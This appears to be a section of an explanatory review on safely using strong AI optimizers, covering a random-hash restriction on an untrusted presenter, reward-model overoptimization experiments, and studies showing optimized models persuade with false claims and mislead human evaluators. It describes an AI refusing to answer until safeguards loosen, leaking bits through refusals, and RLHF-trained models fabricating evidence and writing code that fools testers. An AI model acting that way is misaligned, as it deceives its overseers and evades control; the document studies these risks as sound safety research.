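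Christiano asked Armstrong why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation, which suggests limiting the search in all of these schemes to what the judge can keep up with. An overseer slightly more capable than the AI might then approve its actions one at a time and correct mistakes as they appear, provided the AI could not hide relevant information. Turner and Baker would doubt that a slight advantage is enough. The limit would also restrict human judges to AIs that search only slightly better than humans, and those AIs couldn't design whole futures.

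### Searching where chance allows

*How to safely use an optimizer*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a way to get useful work from a powerful search that people do not trust. It gives the best answer to the presenter-filled list, because the random choice comes before the presenter starts work. In outline:

1. People set a bar and choose a large number *m*.
2. They pick at random a formula, called a hash function, that assigns every possible answer a number from 0 to *m* − 1.
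3. The presenter must return an answer that passes the bar and has the number 0.
4. People check both conditions.

Let *S* be the number of possible answers that pass the bar and *D* the number of those that are dangerous. Each answer has a 1/*m* chance of getting the number 0, so the chance that any dangerous answer remains available is at most

*D*/*m*.

On average *S*/*m* passing answers remain. The formula makes the numbers of any two answers independent, which keeps the variance of that count below *S*/*m*. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that no passing answer remains is at most the variance divided by the square of the average, and so it is less than

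*m*/*S*.

Both risks are small if *m* is far above *D* and far below *S*. With 10^30 passing answers, 10^10 of them dangerous, and *m* = 10^20, each risk is at most one in ten billion. This holds however clever or malicious the presenter is, because the dangerous answers are almost certainly off limits.

First-past-the-post search with Armstrong's numbers required people to inspect 10^100 worlds. Under the random restriction, the presenter does the searching, so people inspect only one answer.

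For whole worlds, *D* has to count every dangerous description, including trivial variants of the same siren world, because a presenter could move a grain of sand in one siren world until its description got the number 0. A larger *m* compensates for the extra descriptions if good worlds have about as many variants as siren worlds do.

It is harder to tell whether dangerous answers are much rarer than passing ones. The post argues that they are, because a dangerous answer must serve a second, hidden purpose, and answers that achieve something difficult are rare. The argument is convincing for a computer program with a back door that exploits an obscure bug, since very few valid programs would contain one. It is less convincing for ambitious goals, and a complete future is about as ambitious as a goal can be. A commenter objected that most drastic plans to make the world safe involve, at some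 point, technology that could take over the world. The post's author accepted that the method suits only goals for which few passing answers involve steps such as releasing the AI.

The presenter can also refuse to answer. People might respond by lowering *m* and asking again, which would be a serious mistake. In the example, the limit on the risk is one in ten billion at *m* = 10^20, but it rises to 10% at 10^11 and gives no protection at 10^10. A presenter that wanted to do harm would stay silent until *m* was that low. Silence at 10^20 should make people suspicious, since an honest and capable search would almost never fail at that level. The post suggests comparing several AIs and modifying those that hold back, though this fails if they all follow the same strategy.

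Each decision to answer or refuse also sends one bit to the outside world. A commenter wondered whether an AI could take over the world with a kilobyte sent this way, which would require about 8,000 questions.

The writer Gwern also objected that the worst dangers may be things a plan leaves out. In his example, people ask for a way to cure cancer and get a long list of computing tasks. They repeat the request dozens of times and find nothing suspicious. But none of the plans sets a new password on the databases, so strangers copy the AI from those databases and strip out its safety training. The AI doesn't need to scheme for this to happen, because ordinary plans are insecure unless somebody works to secure them. The post's author replied that people could keep the AI's computer offline and carry out the plan on another machine, and that defending against accidents and human hackers is easier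 than defending against a superintelligence. Gwern answered that people would once have said the same about connecting language models to the internet.

He also argued that where unsafe plans are common, a tiny amount of malicious choice can do a lot of damage. An AI that could make one yes-or-no choice might use it to select the less secure of two respectable databases. Another commenter pointed out that the restriction lets the AI choose only between whole plans that chance has left available, not which detail to decide. If half of all passing plans use the insecure database and two plans remain, the AI can find an insecure one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick. Making *m* larger would at best bring the risk back to 50%. To lower it further, people would have to know about the password problem and add it to the inspection.

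## Experiments on selecting language-model answers

AI developers routinely have a language model write many answers to a question, score them with a program, and keep the top scorer. This is best-of-*n* selection, where the language model supplies the base distribution and the program's score is the judged score. Nobody can test the same selection step on whole futures and see how the chosen one turns out, but researchers can repeat it thousands of times on answers. They can then check the chosen answers against an answer key or a better judge's scores to measure how true value changes as selection gets stronger.

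Such experiments can show whether top scorers are overrated and how much quality people lose by selecting less strongly. They reveal much less about siren worlds. One bad answer to a maths problem does little harm, so a few terrible choices barely change the average. In most experiments, nobody designed an answer to fool the judge. A developer who selects too strongly can also use a smaller *n* the next day, whereas people choosing a future cannot choose again.

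### A learned scorer in place of the judge

People are too slow to rate every answer, so developers have them compare some pairs of answers and then train a second language model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they prefer. The reward model produces a number instead of text, and training adjusts it until the preferred answer in each pair usually gets the higher number. It can then score as many answers as the developers like. Its scores reflect the mistakes of the people who made the comparisons, and it also makes mistakes of its own, especially on answers unlike those in its training data.

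Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers select strongly for such a score. Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge and treated its score as the true value. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they sampled up to 60,000 answers to a question, kept the one that a smaller model scored highest, and checked its gold score.

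The gold score of the chosen answer rose at first and then fell as *n* grew. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far selection moves the choice away from the base distribution. For best-of-*n* it equals

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

which is about 3.6 for best-of-100. (For a *q*-quantilizer it is ln(1/*q*), or about 4.6 at *q* = 0.01.) If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the average gain in gold score is

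*d* × (*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the small reward model. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The formula also shows what it costs to choose the wrong *n*. The gain is highest at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). Suppose that this happens at 1,000 answers. The gain at other sample sizes is then as follows:

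| Answers drawn | Share of the highest possible gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 91% |
| 1 million | 78% |
| 1 billion | 32% |
| 50 billion | about 0 |

A developer who stops at 100 answers gives up only 5% of the possible gain, and one who stops at 10 gives up about a quarter. Someone who draws 60 times too many answers loses only 9%. The last three rows extrapolate well beyond the data. The decline is gentle partly because no answer in the experiment was catastrophically bad. In a population with one siren worth −1,000, a much smaller excess would wipe out the whole gain.

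Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted preferences little better than chance. A larger answering model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since independent, normally distributed errors would never make the gold score fall. They also name two kinds of failure that their experiment leaves out. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it cannot detect cases in which human judges are mistaken about what they want. The language models were also not capable enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately, so the trends might not hold for models that are. Armstrong's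 argument is mostly about these two failures.

The basic approach has also worked with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law includes the amount of preference data used to train the reward model, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It works for best-of-*n* and for a softer method that shifts probability towards high-scoring answers. They note that too much optimization can make performance level off instead of fall.

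### Tuning the strength of selection

If true value rises and then falls, developers can try to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares several ways to do this. One is to choose the best *n*. Another, soft best-of-*n*, draws *n* answers and picks one at random with a probability proportional to

e^(*λ* × judged score).

At *λ* = 0, every answer in the sample is equally likely to be picked. At *λ* = 2, an answer that scores one point higher than another is about 7.4 times as likely, and at very large *λ* the method becomes best-of-*n*. A developer can therefore keep a large sample and still limit how strongly the score affects the choice.

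The first test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt. For most of them, the researchers set the true value equal to the reward model's score, but among the top-scoring answers they made true value fall as the score rose. When this affected the top 5%, soft best-of-*n* with the best *λ* achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-*n*, starting at around 50 draws. A clear difference is expected at about that point, because 50 draws have a 92% chance of including at least one answer from the top 5%. The test shows that the method can correct this kind of flaw, but because the researchers built the flaw in, it doesn't show that real reward models have it.

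A second test used reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with noise in a quarter of the labels. Another reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the true values. Each small reward model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In runs where true value peaked and then fell, a well-chosen *λ* kept true value at the peak even with large samples. In runs where the score was misleading from the start, the best choice was *λ* = 0, which means picking an answer at random.

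Well-tuned selection thus produces answers almost as good as those from the best *n*. But the tuning requires a sample of true values, which nobody has for whole futures.

### What caution costs with good and bad scorers

Huang and colleagues worked out how the two risks of best-of-*n* depend on the scorer and the base distribution. Let true values lie between 0 and 1, and let *ε* be the scorer's typical error, meaning the square root of its average squared error over the base distribution. Let *C* measure how far the base distribution has to shift to produce the best answers. If answers are simply right or wrong and one in ten is right, *C* is 10. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-*n* falls short of the best answers by at most

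*C*/*n* + *ε*√*n*.

The first term covers the risk that a small sample contains no good answer, and the second covers the risk that a large sample contains an overrated one. Since best-of-*n* makes each answer at most *n* times as likely as in a single draw, the average squared error of the chosen answers is at most *nε*², whose square root is *ε*√*n*.

The best *n* grows with (*C*/*ε*)^(2/3), and at that *n* the shortfall is about (*Cε*²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than *ε*√*C*, and they designed a method that achieves this bound. With *C* = 10 and *ε* = 0.01, the guaranteed shortfall is about 0.1 for best-of-*n* and 0.03 for their method. The difference matters only when good answers vary in quality. If answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* does almost as well.

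Their method sets a cutoff score and never picks an answer below it. Above the cutoff, it multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. They call this pessimism because it guards against the scorer overrating unusual answers. A constant *β* controls the amount of caution, and a larger *β* gives a lower cutoff.

This is closely related to quantilization. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *β* is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8, and the factor rises from 0 at the cutoff to 10 at a score of 1.

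| Rule | Largest factor | Average factor among chosen answers | Average judged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic selection, *β* = 0.02 | 10 | 6.7 | 0.933 |
| Quantilizing, *q* = 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.950 |
| Quantilizing, *q* = 0.15 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.925 |

If people know the average error, the 0.1-quantilizer is better, because it has the same largest factor as the pessimistic rule and a higher average score, as Taylor's theorem requires. But if they know the average *squared* error, the limit on the harm depends on the average factor among the chosen answers, which is lower for the pessimistic rule, so that rule is safer. A quantilizer needs *q* = 0.15 to match it and gets a slightly lower score.

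Huang and colleagues tested the method on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), and college-level questions in maths and chemistry. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and ran both methods on samples of 8,192. The following figures give the change in the number of correct answers compared with no selection, for the open language model Mistral-7B with four reward models.

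| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| GEMMA-RM | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ARMO-RM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, choosing the top-scoring answer did worse than not selecting at all, while cautious selection did slightly better than not selecting. With ARMO-RM, the largest, cautious selection did worse than choosing the top-scoring answer. On GSM8K, it gave about 6% fewer correct answers than best-of-8,192. Most of the other differences are too small to be sure of.

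The comparison also somewhat favors the pessimistic method, because the table uses the best *β* for that method but a fixed *n* for best-of-*n*. Huang and colleagues report that the two perform similarly when developers tune *n* as well. The pessimistic method's main practical advantage is that larger samples do not make its results worse, so a developer can use more computing power without knowing the best *n*. They still have to choose *β*, and the results suffer if it is too high or too low.

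Scorers as bad as OASST may be unusual, since Gui and colleagues found few cases in which the top-scoring answers were worse than average. In the other cases, selecting less strictly by score would often have given worse answers. A developer can find out which kind of scorer they have by checking some answers.

### Minimum scores for some qualities

Another way to limit selection is to stop maximizing some of the scores. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes SITAlign, which maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, and requires another, such as harmlessness, only to reach a minimum. The researchers call this satisficing, but Armstrong's version picks at random among everything that passes.

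They first checked whether a minimum score is enough. A reward model scored answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmless. It judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so pushing the score higher could improve harmlessness only a little. If GPT-4 judged correctly, a random pick from those answers would have less than a 10% chance of being harmful.

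SITAlign builds an answer a word or part of a word at a time. At each step it considers the ten most likely continuations, estimates the final scores each would lead to, and raises the probability of those that help with both requirements. The researchers compared it with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the scores. On a set of prompts about safety, SITAlign's rate of matching or beating the baseline in helpfulness was 22.3% better, again as judged by GPT-4. The weighted sum did better on harmlessness. Raising SITAlign's minimum reduced helpfulness, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off.

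Setting a minimum for one quality can thus sacrifice little, and it frees the search to improve another. But it offers little protection against the errors that worried Armstrong. The minimum applies to the expected score rather than to every answer, so individual answers can fall below it. SITAlign also still maximizes the main score, restrained only by a penalty for moving away from the original model, so it can exploit any flaw in the helpfulness score. The paper does not settle the most important question here, whether satisficing reduces over-optimization.

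### How heavy the tails are

Strong selection is especially risky when errors have heavy tails, because then even independent errors can cancel all the gains from selection. Kwa and colleagues investigated whether reward models' errors have heavy tails. They could not observe the errors directly, so they measured the scores, because if the scores have light tails, the errors very probably do too.

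The experiments used two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger one called Starling. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The OpenAssistant scores on random text and the Starling scores on chatbot text were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify, but chatbot text is much closer to what a developer would select from.

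Random samples seldom reach the extremes of a distribution, so the researchers also ran a search that repeatedly alters a text to raise its Starling score. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and had a probability of about e^−1340 under the chatbot. A model that produced this text 1% of the time would score only about 0.02 higher on average, yet its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original chatbot would be the same as from taking the best of about 1.7 million answers. The search therefore found nothing close to the enormous scores that the heavy-tail theorem requires, although a better search might.

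Light tails do not make strong selection safe. OASST, the reward model that lowered Mistral's accuracy, is also an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and appears to be the same model or a close relative. Independent, normally distributed errors could not have lowered accuracy, so OASST's errors must depend on the answers, with some kinds of wrong answer scoring systematically too high. Kwa and colleagues also think independence fails in practice, and that future reward models might have heavier tails because heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere.

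### Selecting for persuasion

Gao, Khalaf, Huang and their colleagues all varied the strength of selection, but they used programs or answer keys as judges. The studies of persuasion and human approval only compare optimized outputs with unoptimized ones. These studies can show that optimization misleads people, but not whether half as much optimization would mislead them less than half as often.

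*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) comes closest to testing best-of-*n* on human subjects. Across three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models that tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation. For one version of the AI, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the participant's opinion. At every turn, this version generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

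With openly available models, this selection increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. It raised the shift for a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making the model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. For commercial models the average increase was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less variation to select from.

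Extra training and prompting made the models more persuasive mostly by leading them to give more information. Selection by the reward model added about 1.2 checkable claims to each conversation with the open models. But where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate. The false claims were a side effect of selecting for influence, like the flaws of a marketing world.

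Selection also compounds over a conversation, and the conversations lasted seven turns on average. If the AI chooses among 12 replies at each of seven turns, a particular sequence of replies can become up to 12^7, or about 36 million, times as likely as it would be without selection, given what the participant writes. Repeating the experiment with 2, 12 and 100 candidate replies and checking the claims each time would show how quickly accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows.

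Human judges may not be a strong safeguard against a persuasive presenter, even when they are experts at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied language models that compete for the approval of simulated audiences. They optimized the models for success in three settings and compared the results with the originals:

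| Setting | Gain in success | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The misleading content increased even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so disinformation could still be rare after a rise of 188.6% if there was very little of it at first. Simulated audiences may also reward different things from real ones. Still, the pattern is what Armstrong would predict for a presenter optimized only for approval, with no intent to harm.

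### Selecting for human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether optimization makes bad answers look good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. It changes the model instead of choosing among its answers, but it creates the same pressure for answers to look good.

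In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge whether it was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. Training increased the rate at which people approved the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. People also became much more likely to approve wrong ones:

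| Task and training score | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scorer trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general scorer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' comments help explain why. On the questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed every test the students thought of. Its code was also harder to read, so the students relied on those tests even more. They spent slightly longer on these programs, so they were not careless.

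However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training. The reward models for the question task were not given the passage, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded, not whether the answer was correct. The model in training was given passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Around a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

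Chandna and colleagues then repeated the question task with the general scorer, using a newer model and giving both the model and the scorer the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose too. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, but the original paper does not mention it.

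The criticism substantially weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people, but evaluators were still more likely to approve wrong outputs from the models that Wen and colleagues had trained. The two studies suggest that the effect of optimization depends on whether the judge can check the facts. Training for a high score made answers more accurate when the scorer could see the passage, but when it couldn't, a model could raise its score only by sounding right. An inspector who sees 100 facts about a world and has to guess the rest is in a similar position to the scorer that never saw the passage.
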